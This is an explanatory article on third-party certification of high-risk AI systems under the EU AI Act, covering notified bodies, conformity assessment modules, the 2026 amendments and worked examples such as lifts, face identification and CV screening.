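# Third-party certification of high-risk AI before deployment

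## What certification is and who takes part in it

In third-party certification, a body independent of both maker and buyer checks a product, process or organisation against stated requirements. If the requirements are met, the body issues a certificate of conformity. For decades, lifts and many medical devices have had to go through such checks before anyone could sell or use them. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, extends the practice to certain artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

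A high-risk AI system belongs to a class that is subject to the AI Act's main safety and rights requirements. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) describes these classes as uses in which a failure may harm health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name, may check for itself that the system meets the requirements in some classes but needs an outside assessor in others.

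### Why outsiders check at all

A lift passenger cannot see whether the brake will hold, and in most cases neither can the building owner who paid for it. The installer knows more than either of them and gains by overstating the lift's safety, since claiming that the brakes are good costs less than fitting good ones. Economists call this gap in knowledge an information asymmetry. Buyers who cannot tell a sound product from a poor one will not pay extra for the sound one, so careful makers lose business to careless ones.

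Reputation corrects some of this where failures are frequent and public, but the correction can be weak, as it is for lifts. The European Commission, in its *Evaluation of the Lifts Directive 2014/33/EU* (2026), found no official statistics on lift accidents and had to rely on figures from the manufacturers' trade association. Installers rarely hear about accidents in lifts they have fitted. A buyer would therefore have almost no information for comparing the safety records of two brands.

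Buyers could send their own engineers, and some large ones do, but then each buyer pays for the same examination. With a certificate, they can all rely on one examination.

One argument against relying on outside assessors is that the maker knows the design better than they do. For that reason, EU product law leaves the legal duty of conformity assessment with the maker even when an outside body does part of the work. The maker also usually chooses and pays that body, which gives the body a financial interest of its own.

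### First, second and third parties

The common vocabulary comes from two international standards organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". An assessment that ends in a refusal still counts as a conformity assessment.

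In a first-party assessment, the provider of the product or the organisation under assessment does the work itself or uses an outside consultant that the provider controls. For example, an AI company that hires an audit firm to review its model on the company's own terms has carried out a first-party assessment. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the result, as a purchaser, purchasing agent or consumer group does. ISO/IEC also put regulators that enforce consumer protection law in this group. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

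In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) describe a complete first-party assessment. They rebuilt the software of an art installation that reads visitors' emotions from their faces, then assessed it against a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. On the first pass, they found that the data held too little information on age and race to judge fairness. They adapted the data and improved the model, and on the second pass the system met the criteria. They covered only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, leaving out others of similar risk for lack of time. The assessment improved the system, but it had the usual weakness of a first-party check, in that the team chose what to assess and no outsider was there to object.

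Standards writers must produce text that a maker, a buyer or an independent body can each use to check conformity. ANSI, the American standards institute, calls this the neutrality principle. Whoever writes the law or the contract decides whether a third party is necessary.

### The chain from requirement to market surveillance

Such a chain starts with a requirement. Under the EU's lift law, for example, a lift shaft must have free space beyond the car's highest and lowest positions so that nobody working in the shaft gets crushed. An engineer cannot build directly to a goal like this, so a technical standard turns it into construction rules, calculations and tests.

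The assessor then checks the product against the requirement, mainly through testing, inspection and audit. Testing determines a characteristic, such as the load at which a cable breaks, by a fixed procedure. Inspection means examining the product itself, with some room for professional judgement. An audit gathers information, often about how an organisation works, and compares it with criteria set in advance. For AI, Buscemi and colleagues make a similar distinction between controls and tests. A control might confirm that a human operator can take over from the system at any time, while a test might subject the system to extreme loads. They treat the two as complementary because controls show who is accountable for what, but only tests produce evidence of how the system behaves.

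An accreditation body, usually a national one, checks the assessor in turn and formally confirms that it is competent and impartial. Both follow the ISO/IEC 17000 series, a family of standards on assessment. ISO/IEC 17000 defines the terms. ISO/IEC 17065 sets requirements for bodies that certify products, processes and services, 17021-1 for bodies that certify management systems, 17025 for test laboratories, and 17011 for accreditation bodies. Another standard in the series covers the marks that certifiers let makers display, including digital ones, according to iTeh's *ISO/CASCO*, a sales catalogue of these standards.

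The EU adds a step in which a national notifying authority designates assessors to carry out third-party assessments under a given law. These designated assessors are called notified bodies, and many are private companies.

After certification, public authorities carry out market surveillance. They check products already on the market and can demand that they be corrected or withdrawn. The European Commission found that this costs the authorities little for lifts, because notified bodies do most of the checking before sale. That low cost depends on the earlier steps being done properly, but the Commission also reports cases, in lifts and in other sectors, of certificates issued by bodies with no authority to do so or without a proper assessment. Investigators had trouble tracing the products because the manufacturers were reluctant to incriminate themselves.

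### Four things that people call certification

ISO's *Conformity assessment* page defines certification as written assurance from an independent body. ISO does not certify anyone itself, so an "ISO-certified" company holds a certificate from another organization. Everyday use of the word is looser and covers at least four different acts.

When an assessor or authority approves a product design, it asserts that the design, as shown in its drawings and samples, meets the requirements. The approval does not cover whether the factory builds every unit to that design or whether the product is installed properly. In some sectors, the authority's approval of a type allows every unit built to it to be sold.

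Management system certification applies to an organisation. The certifier asserts that the company has procedures for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting its products, and follows them. It asserts nothing about any particular product, so a certified company could still sell a bad AI system. Companies can already be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard from December 2023. Autischer and colleagues point out that the standard contains no technical specification for individual AI systems and that a certificate under it does not establish compliance with the AI Act.

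A licence to operate is permission from a public authority to carry on an activity, such as flying passengers or taking deposits. The authority judges the holder's fitness and can take the licence away. Equipment is approved separately, so a licensed airline still needs approved aircraft.

Finally, the maker can declare, on its own legal responsibility, that the product conforms. A false declaration exposes the maker to penalties, but no independent person has to examine the product.

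### The New Legislative Framework and the CE mark

Most EU product law follows the New Legislative Framework, a 2008 template that covers about 30 product sectors and grew out of a reform of the 1980s. Before that reform, European laws themselves contained the technical detail, and legislators could not keep up with engineers. The European Commission calls this the "Old Approach" in *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022). Now the law states essential requirements and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to such a standard, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A maker may instead choose another technical solution and prove that it meets the law.

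The framework also sets out assessment procedures called modules, lettered A to H. CECheck's *Conformity assessment modules*, an unofficial guide, explains that each sector's law lists the modules a maker may use for each kind of product, and that higher-risk products need one that involves a notified body. The table shows the modules used for lifts and their safety components, with module A added for comparison.

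| Module | What the maker or installer does | What the notified body does |
|---|---|---|
| A, internal control | Tests and documents the product, declares conformity | Nothing |
| B, type examination | Submits the design and a sample | Examines the design and issues a type certificate |
| C2, random checking | Builds to the approved type | Checks products at random |
| D and E, quality assurance | Runs a quality system for production (D) or for final inspection and testing (E) | Approves and audits that system |
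| G, unit verification | Submits the individual product | Examines and tests each one |
| H, full quality assurance | Runs a quality system from design to final test | Approves and audits that system |
| H1, full quality assurance with design examination | As for H | As for H, and also examines the design (for lifts, only where it departs from the harmonised standards) |

A maker puts the CE mark on a product to declare that the product has gone through the procedure the law requires. No authority awards the mark. Where the law allows module A, the maker tests the product, compiles the file, signs the declaration and prints the mark without outside involvement. Ordinary desk lamps are sold this way. If a notified body takes part at the production stage, its identification number appears beside the mark, and buyers can most easily tell the two cases apart by looking for that number.

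People confuse "voluntary certificates" with certificates from notified bodies often enough that the European Commission has posted a warning on its page about lifts. Certification bodies regularly issue voluntary certificates for products covered by EU law without acting as notified bodies. Customs and market surveillance authorities disregard these certificates unless a specific law provides for them.

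The framework covers products only until they are sold, which is its weakest point, especially for software. The European Commission now accepts that nobody can assume a product stays safe after sale, since many products need security updates throughout their lives, and it is revising the rules. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes a planned "European product act" that groups reviews of the framework, standard-setting and market surveillance. In September 2026, the Commission was also drafting a law against non-compliant imports that would introduce a market surveillance fee and centralised enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026).

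### One lift, from drawing to inspection

A passenger lift for a new office block comes under the European Union's *Directive 2014/33/EU* (2014), the Lifts Directive, which covers lifts that carry people and travel faster than 0.15 metres a second. The directive does not allow Module A, and every assessment route it does allow requires a notified body.

The installer's engineers begin with the essential requirements in the directive's first annex. They normally follow EN 81-20, which covers construction and installation, and EN 81-50, which covers design rules, calculations and component tests. The other 12 harmonised standards for lifts build on these two. The engineers buy safety components such as door locks, which have already passed their own assessment and carry their own CE marks.

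A notified body next examines the design under module B and, in the words of the European Union's directive, "verifies and attests" that it meets the essential requirements. The certificate lasts five years and can be renewed. It covers the lift model, and the lift in the office block may not have been built yet.

A lift is complete only once it is installed in its shaft, so the European Union's directive requires a second check there. If the model has passed type examination, the installer can either have a notified body inspect the finished lift or rely on its own quality system, which a notified body has approved and continues to audit. For a one-off design, the installer can skip the type certificate and use unit verification, in which a notified body tests the individual lift and reviews a file that includes design calculations, test reports and the certificates of the safety components.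 When the chosen procedure is complete, the installer signs the declaration of conformity, fixes the CE mark and hands the lift over.

How much the notified body examines depends on the route. Under H1, it assesses whether the installer can verify its own lifts and does not inspect each one. One member state where H1 predominates told the European Commission that too many non-compliant lifts get through as a result. This is a single authority's complaint, without published figures, but it is consistent with how H1 works, because approval is more like certifying a management system than carrying out an inspection. Large companies favour H1. In the Commission's survey, type examination was the most common choice for lifts, named by 24 of 35 respondents, while 20 named H1.

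After handover, each country's own law governs maintenance and periodic inspection. Twenty-one member states have rules on safety upgrades for existing lifts. The trade association reports fewer deaths and serious accidents since the directive's adoption, even though the number of lifts has grown, but more minor accidents to users. Its figures do not separate new lifts from old ones, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from certification rather than maintenance.

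If an owner makes a substantial modification to a lift, such as adding a floor, someone has to assess the lift's conformity again. Stakeholders told the Commission that the term "substantial modification" is so loose that an owner or installer can too easily argue a change falls outside it. They also saw a problem with how the Lifts Directive and the AI Act, which both apply to lifts, define safety components. The Directive lists them by name, while the AI Act defines them more broadly, so control software may be a safety component under one law and not under the other. The Commission agrees that the two definitions need reconciling.

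## Which AI systems need an outside assessment under EU law

Most of the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, including software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or scores borrowers, do not require assessment by a notified body. A provider first checks under Article 6 of the act whether its system is high-risk, then looks up in Article 43 which conformity assessment it must carry out. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, changed both articles in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the old and new wording together.

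### AI in regulated products

Article 6(1) covers AI in products already regulated under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the act. An AI system is high-risk under this provision if it meets two conditions. First, it must itself be a product covered by one of those laws, or its provider must intend it as a safety component of such a product. Second, that law must require a third-party conformity assessment for the product.

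The second condition makes the AI Act depend on choices that legislators made for other reasons, mostly before these products contained machine learning. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps the procedures in the listed laws and concludes that the test ignores any risk the AI itself adds. A product that needed no outside assessment before stays outside the high-risk class even when AI takes over one of its safety functions. The paper's most troubling example is custom-made medical devices. Device law exempts nearly all of them from outside assessment, including some in the higher risk classes, so AI inside them is not high-risk under the AI Act. Their makers therefore avoid both assessment by a notified body and the act's requirements for high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment did not change this.

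Some product laws, such as those on toys and certain boats, let a maker skip the notified body if it follows harmonised standards. Whether such a law "requires" an outside assessment is debatable. Read literally, it does not, so the AI would not be high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues argue the opposite, because Article 43 contains a rule for high-risk products whose makers use this option, and that rule would apply to nothing on the literal reading. The amended text fits their view, since it confirms that a maker can keep the option even when the product contains high-risk AI.

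The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products covered by the eleven laws in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Hardly any of the act applies directly to products covered by Section B, such as vehicles and aircraft, and the EU is to write matching requirements into each sector's own law. Article 43 sets no assessment procedure for these products.

### The listed uses

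Article 6(2) classifies a system as high-risk based on its use, whether or not any product law applies. Annex III lists the uses under eight points, starting with biometrics and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples.

A provider can still conclude that its system is not high-risk. Article 6(3) allows this if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and does one of four limited jobs:

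- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished;
- spotting patterns or deviations in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment that someone else will make.

The exemption never covers profiling, which EU data protection law defines as automated processing that evaluates a person, for instance their work performance or finances. A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database. Authorities can ask to see the reasons, but nobody outside the company approves them first. In most of the listed areas, the provider therefore decides both whether the rules apply and whether its system meets them.

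### Which procedure applies

| System | Procedure | Notified body |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric uses (Annex III, point 1), harmonised standards fully applied | Provider chooses between internal control and outside assessment | Optional |
| Biometric uses, standards missing or only partly applied | Assessment of the quality management system and technical documentation | Required |
| All other listed uses (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | Internal control | None |
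| Products under Annex I, Section A | The product law's own procedure, with the AI requirements added | Usually required |
| Products under Annex I, Section B | Whatever the sector's law provides | Depends on that law |

Internal control consists of three checks set out in Annex VI of the act, which DATUREX's *Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* reprints. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the act's rules. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. Finally, it verifies that how it designed the AI system and how it plans to monitor it after sale match that documentation.

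Whether a biometric system needs an outside assessment depends on standards that mostly do not exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI has appeared, on quality management systems. That standard does not help biometric providers much, because Article 43 refers to standards for the requirements on the system itself, such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, which are still in development. The Commission may write substitutes, called common specifications, but those were also late when legislators amended the act. Under the rules as they stand, a biometric provider would therefore have to go to a notified body.

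Once the missing standards are in place, a provider that follows all of them may assess its own face identification system instead of getting an outside assessment, even though the system is no less intrusive than before.

If police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions are to use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. If a company builds a system on its own general-purpose AI model, or runs the system inside a very large online platform, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment. The Office hands the work to a notified body, and the provider pays.

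Any of these systems needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, which matters for systems that continue to learn in use.

### What changed in July 2026

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and 2 August 2027 for products, but the amending regulation delayed them. Parliament and Council signed it on 8 July 2026, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. Legislators blamed the delay on late standards and on member states that had been slow to set up their authorities.

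They also rewrote Article 43(3), which covers products under Section A. Under the old text, a product could pass without an outside audit of the company's quality management system if the product law did not require one. Jacobs and colleagues criticised both this rule and the Commission's proposed remedy, which added the audit but dropped the examination of the AI system's documentation and the related tests. In their view, some products could then have passed on the basis of paperwork about the organisation alone. The adopted text meets both objections by requiring the audit, continuing surveillance of the quality management system and the examination of the AI system.

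The new Article 43(3) is less clear about makers who use the standards option. One sentence allows them to avoid a notified body only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Another confirms that high-risk AI in a product does not by itself oblige the maker to choose outside assessment. While the AI standards are missing, a notified body would be the safer choice for a toy maker because the condition in the first sentence is explicit, though the maker might cite the second sentence to avoid using one.

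The definition of "safety component" is narrower than before. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar aims unrelated to safety no longer counts. For example, lift software that groups passengers by floor to shorten the wait would probably be excluded. However, a new Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health or safety, even if the provider describes its function as a convenience.

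Machinery moved from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until that law has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

A grace period protects designs already on the market. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without any assessment under the act. The protection has no general end date, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This gives companies a reason to launch early. A provider that sells one face identification system in November 2027 could keep selling that design to private customers for years without a notified body assessing it.

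Under the article, the protection ends when the design changes significantly, but the explanatory recital also contains the phrase "remains unchanged". Software with monthly updates could easily fall between these two standards, and providers and authorities will probably disagree about whether it is still protected.

### Four systems, worked through

**Face identification for a private operator.** A shopping centre wants cameras that compare every visitor's face with a list of people it has banned. Data protection law may rule out the project, but under the AI Act the system counts as remote biometric identification, because it identifies people by comparing them with a database without their active involvement. It therefore falls under point 1 of Annex III. The exemption for limited tasks is unlikely to apply, since guards will act on the matches. The company that developed the system,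 not the shopping centre, has to arrange the assessment. From 2 December 2027 it needs a notified body, unless by then it can apply standards covering all the requirements. Point 1 does not cover a staff entrance that compares a face with the photo on that person's own badge, because that is biometric verification.

A CV-screening tool that scores applicants against a job description and passes the top twenty to a recruiter does not need an outside assessment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places such tools under point 4(a) of Annex III. The provider cannot claim the exemption for tools that only prepare a human decision, because scoring applicants is profiling. From 2 December 2027, Article 43 requires the provider to use internal control, with no notified body, and an outside assessment cannot replace it. The provider could also hire an auditor, but the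 legal declaration would still rest on the provider's own checks. A tool that only converts CVs into a common format has a much better claim to be exempt.

AI software that marks suspected tumours on chest scans is itself a medical device, so it takes the product route. Diagnostic software of this kind normally falls into a device class that needs a notified body, which makes the AI high-risk. From 2 August 2028, the notified body that assesses the device must also check the AI requirements, and the manufacturer can meet the AI Act's quality management rules through the system it already runs for device law. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already give equal or better protection, and it can limit the duplicate AI Act duties there. Device makers will not know the full list of requirements until it does.

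**A factory robot with a learned safety function.** A robot arm uses a trained vision model to slow down when a worker comes near. The model exists to prevent injury, so it is a safety component. The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment for safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A robot that fits this description needs assessment by a notified body under machinery law, not under Article 43. If the manufacturer trains the model once and then freezes it, the manufacturer could argue that the model no longer evolves. If that argument succeeds, the robot might qualify for one of the machinery categories that allow manufacturers to do their own assessment if they follow harmonised standards.

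### The argument over self-assessment

*Recital 125*, on the European Commission's site, explains the legislators' choice. Professional certifiers have experience in product safety, and systems outside that field pose different risks. An engineer who can judge a pressure vessel may not know how to tell whether a ranking of applicants puts women at a disadvantage. Outside assessment should therefore stay limited for systems outside product safety, "at least in an initial phase". Article 43 also reflects the shortage of assessors, since it requires the Commission to consider the capacity of notified bodies before giving them more work.

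Cost is a standing concern in EU product law, though the recital does not mention it. In its guide, the Commission advises legislators to choose the least burdensome procedure that suits the product and its hazards. Supporters of self-assessment can also argue that a provider knows its own system better than an outside assessor does.

The argument for outside assessment of hiring software is that the people it harms may not notice. People notice when a lift fails, but a screening tool that marks down older applicants could run for years because each applicant sees only their own rejection. The European Commission says on its website that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes unfair treatment in hiring hard to establish. Employers are also poorly placed to correct the problem because they rarely learn how rejected candidates would have performed.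 If lifts need outside inspection because their defects can be hidden, the case for inspecting hiring software is stronger.

Under internal control, the provider checks its quality management system once, whereas a notified body must check it repeatedly. Jacobs and colleagues consider a single check inconclusive for a system that keeps learning or whose workings nobody can inspect. They work for Germany's national accreditation body, which has an institutional interest in outside assessment, although they write in their own names. Their point is sound, but it supports repeated checks more than outside ones, since the law could require providers to repeat internal control every year. They also report that other scholars distrust outside assessors because the assessors have contracts with providers.

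Certifiers' inexperience is a good reason to introduce outside assessment slowly, but not to exempt hiring and credit systems from it permanently. Notified bodies will not learn to judge these systems if the law does not require them to be assessed externally. Biometric work will teach them part of it, because it also involves checking whether a system makes more mistakes with some groups than with others.

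Most systems for the listed uses face outside scrutiny only after they are sold. Market surveillance authorities can demand a provider's documentation, and bodies that enforce equality law can obtain it through those authorities. Both need a reason to look at a particular system, and rejected applicants can seldom give them one.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses without a new act of Parliament and Council, though either can block the change. In deciding, it must consider how well internal control has worked. This power runs until August 2029, then renews automatically for five years unless Parliament or Council objects. Because the rules for listed uses start only in December 2027, the Commission will have at most 20 months of experience with them by August 2029.

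## How a notified body is appointed and how it assesses an AI system

High-risk AI in regulated products usually needs assessment by a notified body, and for now the shopping centre's face identification system does too. As of early 2026, no member state had designated a notified body under the AI Act. To be designated, a testing company must first show a national authority that it is independent and competent. It can then assess AI systems under the procedure in Annex VII.

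### From application to notification

Every member state must have at least one notifying authority. The European Commission's *Article 28* page lists the safeguards for these authorities. An authority may not sell assessments or consultancy, and the officials who decide on a candidate must not be the ones who examined it. Its staff need expertise in fields such as AI, information technology and law, including fundamental rights. A state may leave the examination to its national accreditation body.

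A candidate applies in the country where it has its seat. It describes the assessment work and the types of AI system for which it claims to be competent, and attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one. A candidate without accreditation must prove its competence with other documents. Once the authority has notified the Commission and the other member states, they have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate and two months if it does not. If anyone objects, the Commission consults the states and the candidate and then decides whether the authorisation is justified, according to the text of Article 30 on SpringLex, a legal website.

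Jacobs and colleagues report that neither the EU nor any member state has fixed the standard for accrediting these assessors. The umbrella organisation of Europe's accreditation bodies recommends ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, because Annex VII covers technical documentation as well as a management system. The recommendation is sensible but not binding. Accreditation under a general certification standard also does not show that an assessor has anyone on staff who can judge training data, so the notifying authority has to establish that separately.

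### Independence and competence

The European Commission's *Article 31* page sets out what the authority must check. A notified body must be independent of the provider, its competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or do consultancy work that conflicts with their independence. The body may still use assessed systems that it needs for its own operations. Taking a fee from the provider does not breach these rules.

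A notified body must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI, the data and the act's requirements. It may use outside experts only if its own staff can evaluate their work. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of how member states are setting up their authorities, adds that subcontractors must meet the same requirements and that the body must tell the notifying authority about them. The body also needs liability insurance, unless the state carries the liability, and procedures to keep providers' information confidential.

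Article 31 sets no minimum number of staff or years of experience and requires no examination, so two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same candidate. Because a provider may choose its notified body, a lenient authority in one state could let a weak assessor certify systems for the whole EU market. The main protections are the objection period and Article 37, under which the Commission must investigate when there is reason to doubt a body's competence. If the body does not meet the requirements and its own state does not act, the Commission can withdraw the designation itself.

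### Codes for types of AI system

A notified body's designation covers only certain types of AI system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a list of codes for these types to the AI Act as Annex XIV, and both candidate bodies and authorities must use it.

| Code family | What it describes | Number of codes |
|---|---|---|
| AIP | AI in products, with one code for each law in Section A of Annex I | 11 |
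| AIB | Biometric uses: remote identification, categorisation, emotion recognition | 3 |
| AIH | The underlying technology, such as expert systems or machine learning on images | 8 |

Each technology code is used with a code from one of the other two families. For the shopping centre's cameras, the provider would look for a body with AIB 0201 (remote biometric identification) and AIH 0204 (machine learning on images and video). For software that marks tumours on chest scans, the body would need the medical device code and AIH 0204.

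The list divides older technology more finely than newer technology. Conventional machine learning has separate codes for structured data, audio, text and images, while a single code covers all generative AI, including any system built on a general-purpose model. Another covers "other emerging AI technologies", including AI agents. A body could therefore obtain the generative AI code through its experience with text and then assess a system that generates video, unless the authority narrows the designation by some other means. The Commission can add or split codes without a new act of Parliament and Council.

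### Bodies that already certify products

Many likely candidates already hold a designation for medical devices, lifts or other products. The 2026 regulation lets them submit one application and go through one assessment for both the AI Act and the product law, but only where the product law provides for this. A body designated under several product laws applies once, and its AI designation then holds for all of them. It can reuse documents from its earlier designations. Under *Article 29*, it must keep its file up to date so that the authority can monitor it.

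These bodies may also assess AI in products before they are designated under the AI Act, if an authority has already checked their independence, integrity and staff competence against the relevant paragraphs of Article 31 as part of the product-law notification. Some may struggle to show this, because an authority that examined a lift certifier ten years ago had no reason to check whether its engineers understood machine learning.

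All of them must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The article does not say what happens after that date to a body whose application is still pending. A recital in the same regulation describes the interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it in January 2028. The power would then expire six months before it is first needed, when the high-risk rules for products start on 2 August 2028. Only the article is binding, and it sets no end date for the power, so a body that applied on time has a good argument for continuing to use it. It would help if the Commission clarified this before 2028.

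Biometric systems have no similar arrangement, so a body that certifies medical devices cannot assess face identification until a member state has designated it under the AI Act with the right code.

### The quality management system

The European Commission's *Annex VII* page gives the full procedure, which starts with the provider's quality management system. The provider sends the notified body documentation of that system, a list of every AI system developed under it and the technical documentation for each one. It also declares in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body, which stops it from trying several at once and keeping the most favourable result. The body checks the material against Article 17 of the act, which sets the rules for quality management systems, and sends the provider a decision with reasons.

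At this stage the assessor mainly reviews documents. It can judge whether the procedure for testing a new model version makes sense, but it has more difficulty telling whether the engineers followed that procedure before the last release, because the evidence is records that the provider kept.

If the provider later wants to change the quality management system or add an AI system to the list, it must tell the notified body first. The body then decides whether its approval still holds or whether it must reassess.

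### The technical documentation and the data

The provider makes a second application for each AI system it wants to sell. This application contains the technical documentation, which describes how the provider designed and tested the system and will monitor it in use. Small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, may use a simplified form that the notified body must accept, though the body can still ask for more than the form requires.

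The assessor may examine the training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate, where this is relevant and necessary for its work. This is its best chance to find problems that the documentation leaves out. With the face identification system, it could count the older women in the test images, or check whether the same people appear in both the training and test data, which would make the system look more accurate than it is.

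The assessor has much less chance of finding what is missing from the provider's file. Discarded images and test runs that went badly will be there only if somebody kept them and chose to include them. The assessor also depends on the provider's records to know that the developers used the data in the file, and collected and labelled them as described.

A provider that builds a biometric product on another firm's general-purpose model may never have seen the model's training data, and so be unable to give it to the notified body. The 2026 regulation requires the two companies to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and help the supplier will give, and makes a breach of this requirement punishable by a fine. The supplier's obligations depend on the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so a supplier could argue that nobody in the industry hands over training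 data. The notified body has no contract with the supplier, so it would have to work with whatever the provider obtained.

### Further tests and access to the model

Under Annex VII, the provider tests the system and the notified body reviews the results. If the results leave questions open, the body can require more evidence or further tests from the provider. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. A body that finds the provider's report convincing can therefore issue a certificate without running the system. In unit verification of a lift, by contrast, the notified body always tests the lift.

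A notified body can get access to the model itself, including its parameters (the numbers that the model learned in training), only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of verifying conformity and found them insufficient. It must then make a reasoned request, and trade secret law continues to apply. Providers have a legitimate interest in limiting access, since a leaked model could undo years of their work. However, the assessor must prove that it needs access before it can see what access would reveal. Tests from the outside show only how a system behaves on the inputs that somebody thought to try, and an assessor may need to look inside to learn which other inputs to test.

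Annex VII names nobody to settle a dispute over such a request. In practice, the body's leverage is that it can refuse the certificate.

It also leaves open how large a test must be and how many records an auditor should sample. A draft European standard, prEN 18285, should answer some of this. According to VDE, a German testing organisation that would benefit from clear rules, the draft sets out phases, checkpoints and the types of evidence needed for each requirement. Until the standard is final, two competent bodies could examine the same system in very different depth.

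### Decision and surveillance

If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a Union technical documentation assessment certificate. The certificate identifies the provider and the system, gives the conclusions of the examination and lists any conditions. It is based on an examination of the documentation, supported by any tests the body found necessary.

A notified body must give detailed reasons for a refusal. If the fault lies in the training data, the body must explain what was wrong with the data, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again. This rule also applies to AI in products. Retraining could make a late failure very expensive, so providers have a reason to have their data examined early.

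After certification, the notified body audits the quality management system periodically. It may enter the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems, and it may retest certified systems. These audits are its first chance to compare the written procedures with what people do. Annex VII sets no interval between audits and does not mention unannounced visits.

The provider must also report any change to the AI system that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The provider judges which changes to report, so the body will not learn of a change the provider considers harmless unless an auditor finds it.

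Jacobs and colleagues judge that Annex VII largely does what an AI assessment should, since it covers both the organisation and the system and continues after sale. They are right about the design, but the assessor learns how the system performs in use through the provider's own monitoring, so surveillance can be no better than the information the provider collects and passes on.

### How long a certificate lasts and how it ends

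Certificates last up to five years for AI in products and four for the listed uses, according to the European Commission's *Article 44* page. The provider can ask for an extension of the same length, which requires a reassessment. A supplement expires with its certificate.

If the notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets. The response must be proportionate, and the body must give reasons. Article 44 ties this duty to the requirements for the system itself, such as accuracy and human oversight. The quality management rules are in a different section of the act, so the article does not cover a system that still meets those requirements when its provider's quality management has failed. The body could presumably withdraw its approval of the quality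 management system, but the act does not state this explicitly.

There must be a procedure for appealing notified bodies' decisions, "including on conformity certificates issued". This wording suggests that someone other than the provider might challenge a certificate, such as a civil rights group objecting to a face identification system. The article does not specify who may appeal or who decides the appeal.

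If a notified body stops work, its certificates can remain valid for nine months under Article 36, provided that another body agrees in writing to take responsibility for the systems and completes a full assessment within that time. With few bodies on the market, a provider might not find a replacement.

### Use before the assessment is complete

In an emergency, a market surveillance authority can let a system onto its national market before the assessment is finished. activeMind.legal's *Article 46* page lists the accepted reasons as public security, people's lives and health, the environment, and key industrial and infrastructure assets. The authorisation covers specific systems for a limited period, and the assessment must continue without undue delay.

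In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system before requesting authorisation, but they must request it during or straight after the use. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and discard all the results. The European Commission's *Recital 130* page justifies these exceptions by the need to make innovative technology available quickly when safety depends on it.

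The authority may grant the exception only if it concludes that the system meets the act's requirements. It must decide quickly and without the usual assessment, so it will rely heavily on the provider's documents. Other member states and the Commission then have 15 days to object. For AI in products, only the emergency exceptions in the product laws apply.

### Systems under the AI Office

When the AI Office is responsible for the third-party assessment, the provider does not choose its assessor. The new Article 75(1e) applies to systems built on a general-purpose model from the provider's own company or group, and to systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

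The first category excludes AI in regulated products, and biometrics is the only listed use that can require a notified body. The rule will therefore mostly concern biometric products from companies that also make large models. An example would be an emotion recognition service that a model developer builds on its own model.

The provider applies to the Commission, and a notified body does the assessment on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can take the work away immediately if the body does it badly. Unlike in the ordinary route, the provider cannot choose an assessor with a reputation for leniency, and the body risks more by displeasing the Commission than by displeasing the provider.

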